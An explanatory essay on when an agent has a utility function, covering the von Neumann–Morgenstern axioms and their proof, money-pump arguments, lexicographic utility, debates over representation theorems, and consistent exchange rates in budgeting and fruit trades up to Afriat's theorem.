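# When an agent has a utility function: consistent choices among lotteries and coherent trade-offs between resources

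## Preferences, lotteries, resources and utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, and is used by economists, philosophers and computer scientists. An agent here is anything that deliberates and acts, usually a person.

The meaning of "utility" has changed over time. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that gamblers should consider the utility of their winnings rather than the amount, since the same sum does less for someone who is already rich. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill took utility to be pleasure and the absence of pain. Johanna Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that if rationality means maximising one's own expected pleasure, nobody can rationally give up some of that expected pleasure to help another person.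 Writers who still think of utility as something real in the mind now tend to mean strength of desire, and a person can desire someone else's happiness. Many decision theorists no longer treat utility as psychological at all. They start with preferences and use a utility function as a convenient numerical summary of them, which is possible only when the preferences are consistent enough.

### Outcomes and preferences

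An outcome is a way things can turn out, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. Thoma's running example is a plan to live on a boat and sail the Caribbean for a year. "A year on the boat" is too coarse to be an outcome, because Thoma would feel differently about the year if a storm damaged the boat or the money ran out. Thoma cites a rule from the philosopher James Joyce that a description is incomplete if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some circumstance to the same outcome without it. *Preferences and Utility*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, defines outcomes more briefly as whatever the agent has preferences over.

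A preference is a comparison between options. Someone who ranks tea above coffee prefers tea, whether or not they like hot drinks. Decision theorists usually start from the relation "at least as good as" and use it to define strict preference and indifference. An agent strictly prefers tea to coffee if it ranks tea at least as good as coffee but does not rank coffee at least as good as tea. It is indifferent between them if it ranks each at least as good as the other.

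An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, ranking them as equal, or it may have a preferential gap. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) distinguishes the two by whether a small improvement to one option creates a preference. For example, if an agent is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, adding a bill to the first pot will make the agent prefer it, as would any other small improvement. An agent with a preferential gap between two options can still have no preference after one of them gets slightly better.

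Some economists identify preference with choice, so that preferring tea to coffee just means taking tea when both are on offer. Most philosophers regard preference as a judgement that explains the choice. Wolfgang Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives reasons to distinguish preference from choice. A person who takes the tea may have been indifferent and picked at random, and a person who turns down a banana may have believed it was made of wax. Some comparisons could hardly come up as choices. For example, the standard method for measuring utility might require knowing how someone ranks peace in Syria against a lottery between peace in Syria and being able to play the piano. Anyone who seriously received that offer would learn something startling about the world from it, and would no longer have the beliefs that the question was meant to probe.

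### Lotteries and resources

A lottery is a list of outcomes and their probabilities, which add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example with three cash prizes: a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. The term also covers risks outside gambling. If there is a 50% chance that Thoma's boat is seaworthy, moving aboard is a lottery between a year without storm damage and a year with it. A prize can also be another lottery, as when a coin toss decides which of two raffle tickets a person gets.

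A resource is something that adds up and that the agent prefers to have more of, other things equal. Money and time are examples. Three dollars and four dollars make seven, and most people would rather have seven dollars than three or four. Money is still a resource if each extra dollar matters less than the last, as it may for someone whose life is changed by their first thousand dollars but who barely notices their hundredth thousand, as long as they still prefer more.

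Resources let us judge that an agent has done badly without first deciding what it ought to want, because we can check whether it followed a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative does better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. For example, paying $12 for a theatre seat is dominated if the next window sells the same seat for $10. Paying $12 for a better seat is not dominated, even if someone who dislikes the theatre would think it foolish.

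### Three toppings and a penny

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, shows in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) how a person's preferences can lead to a dominated strategy. Suppose a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. None of these preferences is odd by itself. A waiter is about to serve the diner a slice of mushroom but offers to swap it for pineapple for one penny, and the diner pays. Before the pineapple arrives, the waiter offers to swap it for onion for free, and then to swap the onion for mushroom, also for free. The diner accepts both offers. This strategy is dominated because the diner ends up with mushroom and one penny less, when refusing every offer would have left them with the same slice and the penny.

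A diner with a consistent ranking cannot complete this circle of swaps. Three toppings have six possible strict rankings (thirteen if ties are allowed), and under each of the six the diner refuses at least one swap. A diner who ranks onion first, pineapple second and mushroom last pays the penny, takes the free onion and stops there, a penny poorer but with a slice they like better. A diner who ranks mushroom first never pays the penny. The argument rules out a combination of preferences, but it gives no reason to like or dislike pineapple.

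One objection is that the diner's preference for pineapple may be real but too weak to be worth a penny. Yudkowsky replies by asking the reader to imagine a stronger preference, such as the preference for one's house not to burn down. Another objection is that no harm may have been done, since the waiter now has the penny. The example can then use time instead of money, because nobody gains the minutes that the diner spends swapping slices. Yudkowsky borrows a version of this from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in which someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose wastes a lot of time in taxis.

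A more serious worry is that the diner considers each offer separately, when someone who saw all three coming might have refused the first. A stronger criticism of an agent is that it can be exploited by a money pump, a series of offers, known in advance, that it accepts one by one and that leaves it with a sure loss. Yudkowsky describes such demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. The pizza story makes it plausible that circular preferences lead to losses, but it does not establish that every agent without a utility function must give something up for nothing.

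### Numbers that rank and numbers that average

When there are finitely many outcomes, we can turn a consistent ranking into a utility function by scoring each outcome by the number of outcomes it is at least as good as, including itself. A diner who ranks onion over pineapple over mushroom gets the scores 3, 2 and 1. This method fails for the circular diner. Each topping is at least as good as itself and one other, so all three score 2, which would mean that the diner is indifferent among toppings, even though he pays to change them. No other scores would work either, because onion's would have to be higher than pineapple's, pineapple's higher than mushroom's, and mushroom's higher than onion's.

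According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a utility function can reproduce an agent's ranking of a finite set of options exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for every pair of options, the agent ranks one above the other or ranks them as equal. It is transitive if, whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, X is at least as good as Z.

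A function of this kind is an ordinal utility function, which means that only the order of its numbers matters. In Schwarz's example, a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent these preferences, and so do 100, 0 and −8. Any increasing transformation, meaning any change that keeps larger numbers larger, gives another function that represents the same preferences. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists, the ordinalists, held that utility was only ordinal, because people's choices gave no evidence of anything more.

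An ordinal utility function is not enough to rank lotteries, though. The usual score for a lottery is its expected utility, which is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the diner's utilities are 0 for mushroom, 3 for pineapple and 5 for onion, and the choice is between a certain slice of pineapple and a coin toss between mushroom and onion. The coin toss has an expected utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 5 = 2.5, which is less than 3, so the diner should take the pineapple. Squaring the utilities gives 0, 9 and 25, which rank the three toppings in the same order. But the coin toss now has an expected utility of 12.5, which is more than the pineapple's 9, so the diner should take the coin toss.

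| | Original utility | Squared | Doubled, plus 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Pineapple | 3 | 9 | 13 |
| Onion | 5 | 25 | 17 |
| Coin toss between mushroom and onion | 2.5 | 12.5 | 12 |
| Better of pineapple and the coin toss | Pineapple | Coin toss | Pineapple |

Doubling the utilities and adding 7 doesn't change how expected utility ranks lotteries, and neither does replacing every utility *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive. Because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, its expected utility changes from *E* to *aE* + *b*, so the order of the lotteries stays the same. These are the only changes to the utilities that ensure expected utility still ranks every lottery as the agent does. A utility function that can be changed only in these ways is called cardinal.

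Temperature scales also have arbitrary zero points. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and twenty is 68, so "twice as hot" on one scale is not twice as hot on the other. For the same reason, a cardinal utility function can't show that one outcome is twice as good as another. Rescaling does preserve the ratios between differences. In the table, the step from mushroom to pineapple is one and a half times the step from pineapple to onion, both in the original column (3 against 2) and in the doubled one (6 against 4). Squaring the original utilities does not preserve this ratio, because the steps become 9 and 16.

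Utility functions also can't be used to compare how much different people value an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people with exactly the same preferences over holidays, including lotteries over them. One would be thrilled to visit their shared favourite destination, while the other considers it only the least bad option, yet the same utility function represents both people's preferences.

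A preference for tea over coffee shows only which is higher, so the ordinalists challenged others to say what in an agent could fix the sizes of these steps. Frank Ramsey found an answer in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. Both rely on how the agent chooses when the outcome is uncertain. A diner who takes the certain pineapple over the coin toss reveals something about the distances between toppings as well as their order.

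### Fitting a function and computing one

An agent can have a utility function without having any numbers in its head. Schwarz compares utility with length. A pencil can be 19 centimetres or 7.48 inches long, but neither number is written anywhere in the pencil. The standard example in economics is the expert billiard player from Milton Friedman's 1953 essay, who knows none of the formulas for the best angles but plays much the same shots that the formulas would give. According to Arbital's online explainer *Utility function*, an agent's behaviour can be consistent with one or more utility functions even if the agent represents none of them.

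An agent can also calculate utilities without choosing according to them. A person could score every flat on a spreadsheet, add up the columns, and then sign the lease on whichever one had the nicest light that afternoon. Their choices need not fit the utilities they calculated, or any other utility function.

Thoma points out that a theorem that an agent *can be represented* as maximising expected utility does not show that the utilities in the representation are the agent's actual desires, since other representations may fit the same preferences. Those who take utility to be a real psychological quantity therefore need a further argument linking the utilities in the representation to those desires. Those who take utility to be only a summary of preferences need no such argument, but they must accept that an agent whose preferences do not fit together has no utility function to maximise.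 For them, the advice to maximise expected utility amounts to the advice to have preferences that fit together. In this second sense, having a utility function is a matter of the pattern in what an agent prefers and chooses, which an observer could in principle check without examining the agent's internal workings.

### Two conditions

The first condition for having a utility function is that all the agent's preferences among lotteries are consistent with one another, a requirement von Neumann and Morgenstern spelled out in four axioms. *Pinpointing Utility* gives an example. Someone is indifferent between a tasty sandwich and a 1-in-500 chance of being a whale for a day, and also between the sandwich and a 30% chance of sun instead of the usual rain. If an ordinary rainy day without a sandwich has utility 0 and being a whale has utility 1, then the sandwich has utility 1/500. A sunny day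 has utility 1/150, since 30% of that equals the utility of the sandwich. This person should therefore be indifferent between certain sunshine and a 1-in-150 chance of being a whale. If they are not, no utility function with expected utility fits all three judgements.

The second condition is that all the agent's trades, whether of money, time, fruit or a hospital's budget, are consistent with a single set of relative values. This condition can apply even when no chance is involved. Suppose someone pays $20 in the morning to free up an hour, then gives up an equally useful hour in the afternoon for $10. They end the day with the same number of free hours and $10 less than if they had made neither trade. No single value for an hour explains both trades, because the first makes sense only if an hour is worth at least $20 and the second only if it is worth at most $10.

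## From consistent choices among lotteries to a utility function

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences among lotteries a utility function can reproduce. Their theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and every lottery over them, including mixtures of lotteries. In a mixture, a biased coin decides which of two lotteries the agent plays. Suppose one lottery offers a 70% chance of a holiday in Paris and another offers 20%. If the coin picks the first lottery 60% of the time, the overall chance of the holiday is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 50%.

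### Four axioms and an equivalence

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, list the four axioms. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, are the conditions that a ranking of outcomes already had to meet, now applied to all lotteries. The other two take roughly this form, where *L*, *M* and *N* are any lotteries:

- Independence: *L* is at least as good as *M* if and only if a mixture of *L* and *N* is at least as good as a mixture of *M* and *N* in the same proportions. (*N*'s share must be less than 100%.)
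- Continuity: if *L* is at least as good as *M*, and *M* is at least as good as *N*, then for some probability *p* the agent is indifferent between *M* and a mixture that gives *L* with probability *p* and *N* otherwise.

A coin flip illustrates independence. Someone who prefers Rome to a remote village should also prefer "Rome on heads, Paris on tails" to "the village on heads, Paris on tails". Both gambles give Paris on tails, so they differ only in what heads gives.

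The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* from outcomes to numbers such that, for all lotteries *L* and *M*,

*L* is at least as good as *M* exactly when EU(*L*) ≥ EU(*M*).

Here EU(*L*) is the expected utility of *L*. Any other utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries the same way has the form *au* + *b*, with *a* positive.

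For the "only if" half, suppose the function exists. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so the preferences are complete and transitive. When we compare two mixtures that share *N*, the contribution of *N* cancels, which gives independence. For continuity, the probability we need is (EU(*M*) − EU(*N*)) / (EU(*L*) − EU(*N*)), or any probability at all if *L* and *N* are equally good. An agent that violates any of the axioms therefore has no utility function of this kind.

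### Building the scale

The "if" half is harder, because it has to produce numbers from preferences alone. Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* (1926) does this with coin tosses. It treats the step from β up to α as equal to the step from δ up to γ when a person is indifferent between a coin toss for α or δ and one for β or γ. Ramsey only sketched the mathematics, and Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, calls the resulting theorem "somewhat incomplete".

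Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gives a computer-checked proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and illustrates it with a traveller who prefers Paris to Rome and Rome to a remote village. The proof starts by picking a best outcome, A, and a worst outcome, C. Both exist because the list of outcomes is finite and the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. If A and C are equally good, the agent is indifferent among all the outcomes, and we can score them all 0. Otherwise we set *u*(A) = 1 and *u*(C) = 0, so for the traveller, Paris gets 1 and the village gets 0.

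To place Rome between them, we offer the traveller a choice between Rome for certain and a lottery that gives Paris with probability *p* and the village otherwise. The traveller chooses Rome when *p* is 50%, the lottery when it is 75%, and Rome again when it is 62.5%. Halving the interval each time brings us closer to the probability at which the preference switches, which is 70% in this example. Continuity guarantees that the traveller is exactly indifferent at some probability, and we use that probability as Rome's utility, so *u*(Rome) = 0.7.

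This works only if there is a single such probability, and independence guarantees this. Compare a 70% chance of Paris with a 60% chance, where the alternative is always the village. Both lotteries contain a 60% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of the village. They differ only in the remaining 10%, which is Paris in one and the village in the other. By independence we can ignore the shared 90%, so the traveller must prefer the 70% chance. In general, a larger chance of the best outcome is better, so the traveller cannot be indifferent between Rome and two different chances of Paris.

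Suppose a travel agent offers the traveller an even chance of Rome or the village. Rome is exactly as good as a 70% chance of Paris, so by independence, replacing Rome with that lottery makes the offer no better or worse. The traveller then has a 50% chance of a 70% chance of Paris, or 35% overall, with the village otherwise. The traveller should therefore prefer a 40% chance of Paris to the offer, even though nobody asked them to compare the two.

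The same procedure works for any lottery. We replace its outcomes one at a time with equally good lotteries between A and C. By independence, each replacement leaves the lottery as good as before, so by transitivity the final lottery is as good as the original. If the original lottery gave outcomes with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, and their utilities are *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, the final lottery gives A with probability *q*₁*u*₁ + *q*₂*u*₂ + … and C otherwise. This sum is the original lottery's expected utility. Since the agent prefers a larger chance of A, it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

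If there are ten outcomes and we know which is best and which is worst, the points of indifference for the other eight determine how the agent ranks all of the infinitely many lotteries over the ten.

We can also extend the scale beyond its original ends, as Schwarz shows in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. If the traveller is indifferent between Paris for certain and a coin toss between a safari and the village, the safari has utility 2. If the village is exactly as good as an 80% chance of Paris and a 20% chance of a week in hospital, that week has utility −4, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0.

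Turning the two-stage gamble into a flat 35% chance relied on an assumption that is not among the four axioms. The agent must care only about the final outcomes and their overall probabilities, not about the number of draws. Schwarz lists this as a fifth axiom, the reduction of compound lotteries. The textbook section *Preferences and Utility* calls it "no fun in gambling" and has six axioms because it also lists the preference for larger chances of better outcomes separately. Statements with four axioms build the assumption into the definition of a lottery. According to the textbook, any enjoyment of the suspense of a second draw belongs in the description of the outcome, so someone who feels it is not a counterexample.

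### What the numbers mean

To prove that the scale is unique, suppose another function *v* also reproduces the agent's preferences through expected utility. Take any outcome B with *u*(B) = *p*. The agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise, so *v* must score them equally:

*v*(B) = *p* × *v*(A) + (1 − *p*) × *v*(C) = (*v*(A) − *v*(C)) × *u*(B) + *v*(C).

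This has the form *au* + *b*, where *a* is *v*(A) − *v*(C), which is positive because A is better than C, and *b* is *v*(C). The numbers we choose for the best and worst outcomes determine the numbers for all the others. If the village gets 1 and Paris gets 5, Rome must get 4 × 0.7 + 1 = 3.8.

The construction also gives a definite meaning to the ratios between differences in utility. The difference between the village and Rome is 0.7 and the difference between Rome and Paris is 0.3, a ratio of 7 to 3. The traveller would give up a guaranteed Rome for a gamble between Paris and the village only if the odds in favour of Paris were at least that high.

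The ratio does not necessarily measure how much more the traveller would enjoy one holiday than another, because it comes only from choices among gambles. *Preferences and Utility* describes an agent who would need more than a 73% chance of a million dollars to give up a certain half million. If nothing has utility 0 and a million has utility 1, half a million has utility 0.73, so the first half million counts for 2.7 times as much as the second. These utilities could be the same whether the agent has little use for the second half million or could use it very well but hates the thought of ending up with nothing. The same agent would pay $1,000 to remove a 0.03% chance of losing the whole million, although the average loss is only $300, which is why insurance companies can make a profit.

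### Preferences without continuity

Suppose the traveller considers death so bad that any chance of it is worse than any holiday. Consider a lottery that gives Paris with probability *p* and death otherwise. When *p* is 1, the lottery is just Paris, which the traveller prefers to Rome, but at any lower *p* the traveller prefers Rome. No value of *p* makes the traveller indifferent between the lottery and Rome, so continuity fails. Shakerinava and colleagues study preferences of this form, with critical safety requirements for AI systems in mind.

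No single number for death can reproduce these preferences. If death has utility −1,000,000, a one-in-ten-million chance of it lowers the expected utility of a trip to Paris by only about 0.1, so the risky trip to Paris still has a higher expected utility than a safe one to Rome. A more negative number only lowers the probability at which this happens. Minus infinity doesn't work either, because every lottery with any chance of death would then have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the traveller would be indifferent between a tiny risk of death and certain death.

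Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 how to represent the preferences of an agent that satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but not necessarily continuity. As Shakerinava and colleagues state the result, each outcome has a list of numbers instead of a single number. The agent averages each entry separately, using the probabilities, and compares the resulting lists lexicographically, the way a dictionary orders words, so the first entry at which two lists differ decides the ranking. For example, Paris could have the list (0, 1), Rome (0, 0.7), the village (0, 0) and death (−1, 0). A one-in-a-million chance of death, with Paris otherwise, then averages to (−0.000001, 0.999999). The agent prefers a safe week in the village, because −0.000001 is less than 0. If one entry is enough, continuity holds and the agent has an ordinary utility function.

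The numbers in these lists are less fixed than ordinary utilities. Besides rescaling and shifting each entry, we can add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one without changing the preferences they represent. Death could also have the list (−1, 50), since its second number never affects a comparison with a safe holiday. According to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered lexicographic utility in 1947.

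People disagree about whether a reasonable agent could violate continuity. Many feel that no odds would persuade them to risk their life for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, and so accept a very small chance of being killed by a car. This is a strong objection to the claim that people have lexicographic utility. Almost everything a person does slightly changes their chance of dying, so someone who really put survival first would rarely get to weigh anything else. The reply is a weaker objection to building a machine with lexicographic utility, because the designer can specify which risks count. In one of Shakerinava and colleagues' examples, an agent gives up a larger reward when the route to it is more dangerous, but takes it when both routes are equally safe.

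Without completeness, a set of utility functions can replace the single one, and the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. *Lipschitz Bernoulli utility functions* (2021) credits this result to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok. Without transitivity, preferences can go round in a circle, like those of the diner with the three toppings, and no utility function can represent them. Without independence, an agent may still rank whole lotteries consistently, but no assignment of utilities to the outcomes will reproduce that ranking as a ranking by expected utility.

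### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem takes probabilities as given. This is reasonable for roulette, but less so for a climber deciding whether to attempt a dangerous summit, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The main danger is the weather, and even with good weather statistics for the region, the climber has to judge how reliable they are and whether they apply to that day. Other theorems derive both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, but they need further axioms.

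The theorem also cannot show on its own that an agent who violates the axioms will end up worse off, because the axioms do not mention trades, prices or a sequence of offers. Thornley stresses in *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorem does not imply that such an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. The traveller who avoids every risk of death misses many good holidays, but gets something they value more in return. The claim that violating an axiom leads to a sure loss needs a separate argument, such as a money pump.

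The theorem also does not show how an agent makes its decisions. A traveller could score Paris 1, Rome 0.49 and the village 0, and rank lotteries by the average of the *square roots* of these scores. The square roots are 1, 0.7 and 0, so this traveller makes the same choices as the one we began with. The uniqueness proof assumed that the expected value of *v* also ranks the lotteries correctly, so it does not rule out an agent that combines different scores by a different rule, or one that has no scores at all.

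### Being representable and being a maximiser

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem belongs to a family of results called representation theorems. Philosophers have often used these theorems to define what it is to desire something to a certain degree, and to justify the rule that people ought to maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the theorems can do neither. They mainly discuss theorems that derive probabilities as well as utilities, but their arguments about utilities also apply to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

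Like Thoma, they distinguish being representable as a maximiser from being one. For example, a bank machine can be represented as a tireless human teller without being one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger, yet he still prefers and chooses the actions that keep her safe. Since his preferences have not changed, the theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, which no longer describe what he wants.

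A similar gap affects the advice to maximise expected utility. In another of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, drinking a glass of old malt whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. If his preferences as a whole match those of some possible puritan who does maximise expected utility, Jones satisfies every axiom, so the axioms give us no grounds to criticise him for wasting the whisky.

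To close the gap, a defender could add the assumption that the utilities in the representation are the agent's real desires. Meacham and Weisberg reply with a dilemma. If the assumption is a claim about human psychology, the evidence is against it. For example, many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Psychologists have theories that predict such choices better than expected utility does. Restricting the claim to people who satisfy all the axioms avoids this evidence, but only because nobody has studied such people. If the assumption is instead a definition of "utility", then anyone who has utilities maximises them automatically, and advising them to do so is pointless. Most people would also have no utilities at all, because their preferences break the axioms.

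*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* replies to the charge that the definition makes everything trivial. To measure any hidden quantity, including utility, we must assume some connection between it and things we can observe, such as choices among lotteries. The procedure can also fail. Because the traveller will accept no risk of death, no probability makes a gamble between Paris and death exactly as good as Rome. So not every agent comes out as a maximiser, and people can follow or ignore the advice to satisfy the axioms. This answers the charge of triviality but does not help with Holmes, whose preferences are an unreliable measure of his desires. Schwarz lists the claim that the function is the agent's true utility function as a separate premise in the argument for maximising expected utility.

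A more radical reply treats utility as only a summary of preferences, which Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, calls the "formalist" view. The blow to the head then changes what Holmes wants but not his utility function, so there is no gap to close. Meacham and Weisberg object that if we only want people to choose as if they maximised expected utility, we don't need the theorem, because we could ask them to satisfy the axioms. They are right that the theorem adds no requirement. But we need it to know that eight answers about ten outcomes fix an agent's ranking of every lottery over them, which is hardly obvious from the axioms.

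A formalist, however, cannot explain Holmes's choices by his utilities, since the utilities only summarise the choices. The formalist view also makes having a utility function very demanding, because the agent must completely rank infinitely many lotteries. Wedgwood argues that even a fully rational agent need not do so. A realist takes utility to be the actual strength of a person's desires, and so can hold that those desires have definite strengths even if the person leaves some lotteries unranked. But the realist then needs evidence for those strengths that the theorem cannot provide.

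## From coherent trades to consistent exchange rates

The second condition for a utility function is that all an agent's trades fit one set of relative values, or exchange rates. Spending counts as a trade, because a hospital that buys a scanner gives up whatever else the money could have bought. An agent whose trades don't fit one set of rates has usually given something up for nothing.

### One price for a life

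In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky imagines Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend and a long list of options. Robert wants to save as many lives as possible, counts every life equally and does not care about money at all. The list includes these three options:

| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train nurses to insert central lines hygienically | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
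| Buy a dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
| Obtain a liver for Johnny, who is five | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

Suppose Robert pays for the liver but turns down the dialysis machine. Paying for the liver makes sense only if a life is worth at least $1 million, and turning down the machine makes sense only if a life is worth at most about $33,000, so no single value of a life fits both decisions. Robert has also failed by his own standard, because buying the machine instead would have saved three people rather than one and left $900,000 for other options.

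The same reasoning applies to the whole list. If Robert funds one option and rejects another that costs less per life, he can save more people by moving money from the first to the second, provided he can move it in small enough amounts. So if he is already saving as many people as possible, nothing he funds costs more per life than anything he rejects. Any price per life between the most expensive option he funds and the least expensive one he rejects is then consistent with all his decisions. For example, if he accepts every option below $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and there are none in between, his decisions are consistent with valuing a life at $510,000 or at $590,000.

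The converse is also true. If Robert funds exactly those options that cost less than $500,000 per life, no other selection saves more lives for the same money. To see this, score each option by the number of lives it saves, minus one for every $500,000 it costs. Every option he funds has a positive score and no option he rejects does, so no other selection has a higher total. Saving more lives for the same money would require a higher total.

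Robert doesn't care about money itself, so the price only measures what a dollar could have done elsewhere in the hospital. He might even think it wrong to put a price on life, and simply move money around until he can't find a way to save anyone else. Other decision-makers write their exchange rates down. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, publishes the "moral weights" it uses to compare programmes with different benefits, such as preventing a child's death and raising a family's income.

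### The price of the last dollar

Suppose the hospital has two departments. Spending *x* million dollars on the first saves *f*(*x*) lives, and spending *y* million on the second saves *g*(*y*). Robert wants to make *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) as large as possible when *x* + *y* = 100. If the returns change smoothly and both departments get some money, the best split satisfies

*f*′(*x*) = *g*′(*y*) = λ.

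Here *f*′(*x*) is the first department's marginal return, the number of extra lives it would save per extra million dollars, and *g*′(*y*) is the second's. If the second department's marginal return were higher, moving a small amount *d* from the first to the second would save about (*g*′(*y*) − *f*′(*x*)) × *d* more lives. So whenever the marginal returns differ, Robert can save more lives by moving money. The Lagrange multiplier λ is how many more lives he could save if his budget grew by a million dollars. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the price of a life in millions of dollars.

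For example, let *f*(*x*) = 6√*x* and *g*(*y*) = 8√*y*. If each department gets $50 million, they save about 99 lives in total, and an extra life then costs about $2.4 million in the first department and $1.8 million in the second. Robert does best by moving $14 million to the second department, which leaves $36 million in the first and $64 million in the second. The hospital then saves 100 lives, and an extra life costs $2 million in either department.

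The average cost per life is only $1 million, because the first dollars in each department save more lives than the last ones. Consistency requires the departments to have the same marginal cost per life, but not the same average cost.

The price also depends on the budget. With $400 million, Robert's best plan would save 200 lives, and the price of an extra life would rise to $4 million. His aims have not changed, but he has already funded the cheaper opportunities. He needs a single price across everything he could fund from the same budget, but the price can change from year to year.

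Large, indivisible options complicate this. An option that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million costs only $2,000 per life, but Robert can't afford it. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Robert has $4 million left and is offered two options: saving 15 lives for $5 million or 8 lives for $4 million. He can afford only the second, so he accepts a price of $500,000 per life and rejects one of about $333,000. No single price per life fits both decisions, even though he is saving as many people as he can. The argument for a single price therefore works only for options that are small compared with the budget.

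### Children, grandparents and fruit

Robert might not count every life equally. Suppose he moves $100,000 from saving eight 70-year-olds to saving two children. He saves six fewer people, which is reasonable only if he values a child at least as much as four 70-year-olds. But suppose he also gives up saving one child elsewhere to save two 70-year-olds, which makes sense only if he values a child at most as much as two 70-year-olds. If he made the second trade twice, he would save the same number of children as before he made any trades, and four fewer 70-year-olds.

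Yudkowsky makes the same point with a less distressing example, in which Alice trades fruit:

| Trade | Apples afterwards | Oranges afterwards | Makes sense at fixed rates only if an orange is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 8 | 1 | |
| 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 | at least 4 apples |
| 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 | at most 2 apples |
| 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 | at most 3 apples |

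Alice ends up with three fewer apples than she started with and the same number of oranges. Her strategy is dominated, however much she likes oranges, because she could have kept all eight apples by refusing every trade.

Suppose someone values an orange at 2 apples, a plum at half an apple and a strawberry at a tenth of an apple. They will swap 4 strawberries for a plum, because 0.4 is less than 0.5, but not 40 strawberries for an orange and an apple, because 4 is more than 3. We can assign any basket a number by adding up what its contents are worth in apples, and these numbers form a utility function over baskets. This function describes how the person trades fruit for fruit, but its average over a gamble's possible outcomes need not predict which gambles they will take.

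### Rates that change with holdings

Fixed exchange rates are too strict for most people, because what they will trade depends on what they already have. Someone with plenty of apples will usually give up more of them for an orange than someone with plenty of oranges would. Suppose Ben likes fruit salad and scores a basket by multiplying the number of apples by the number of oranges. With 8 apples and 1 orange, he would give up 3 apples for a second orange, which would raise his score from 8 to 10. With 2 apples and 4 oranges, he would sell an orange for only 2 apples, which would raise his score from 8 to 12. He buys an orange for 3 apples in one situation and sells one for 2 in the other, yet both trades raise his score.

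Ben's exchange rates hold only at the margin, that is, for small trades from what he currently has. The rates can vary as his holdings change, but a consistent utility function must generate them.

Alice's holdings also changed as she traded, but the same defence doesn't work for her. If each trade had given her a basket at least as good as the one before, then by transitivity 5 apples and 1 orange would be at least as good as 8 apples and 1 orange. So at least one of her trades must have made her worse off, whether or not her exchange rates were fixed. In other cases, a trader can make trades that fit no set of fixed rates without following a dominated strategy.

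### Afriat's theorem

An observer who sees only a list of purchases does not know whether the buyer has Ben's utility function, another one or none. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved a theorem that lets the observer check whether any utility function fits the list.

Suppose on Monday apples cost $2 and oranges cost $1, and a buyer takes 4 apples and 1 orange. On Tuesday apples cost $1 and oranges cost $2, and the buyer takes 1 apple and 4 oranges. Each basket costs $9. But Tuesday's basket would have cost only $6 on Monday, leaving $3 for more fruit, so the buyer must have preferred Monday's basket. On Tuesday, Monday's basket would also have cost only $6, so the buyer must have preferred Tuesday's. No utility function can rank each basket above the other. Buying Tuesday's basket on Monday and Monday's on Tuesday would have gotten the buyer the same 5 apples and 5 oranges for $12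 instead of $18.

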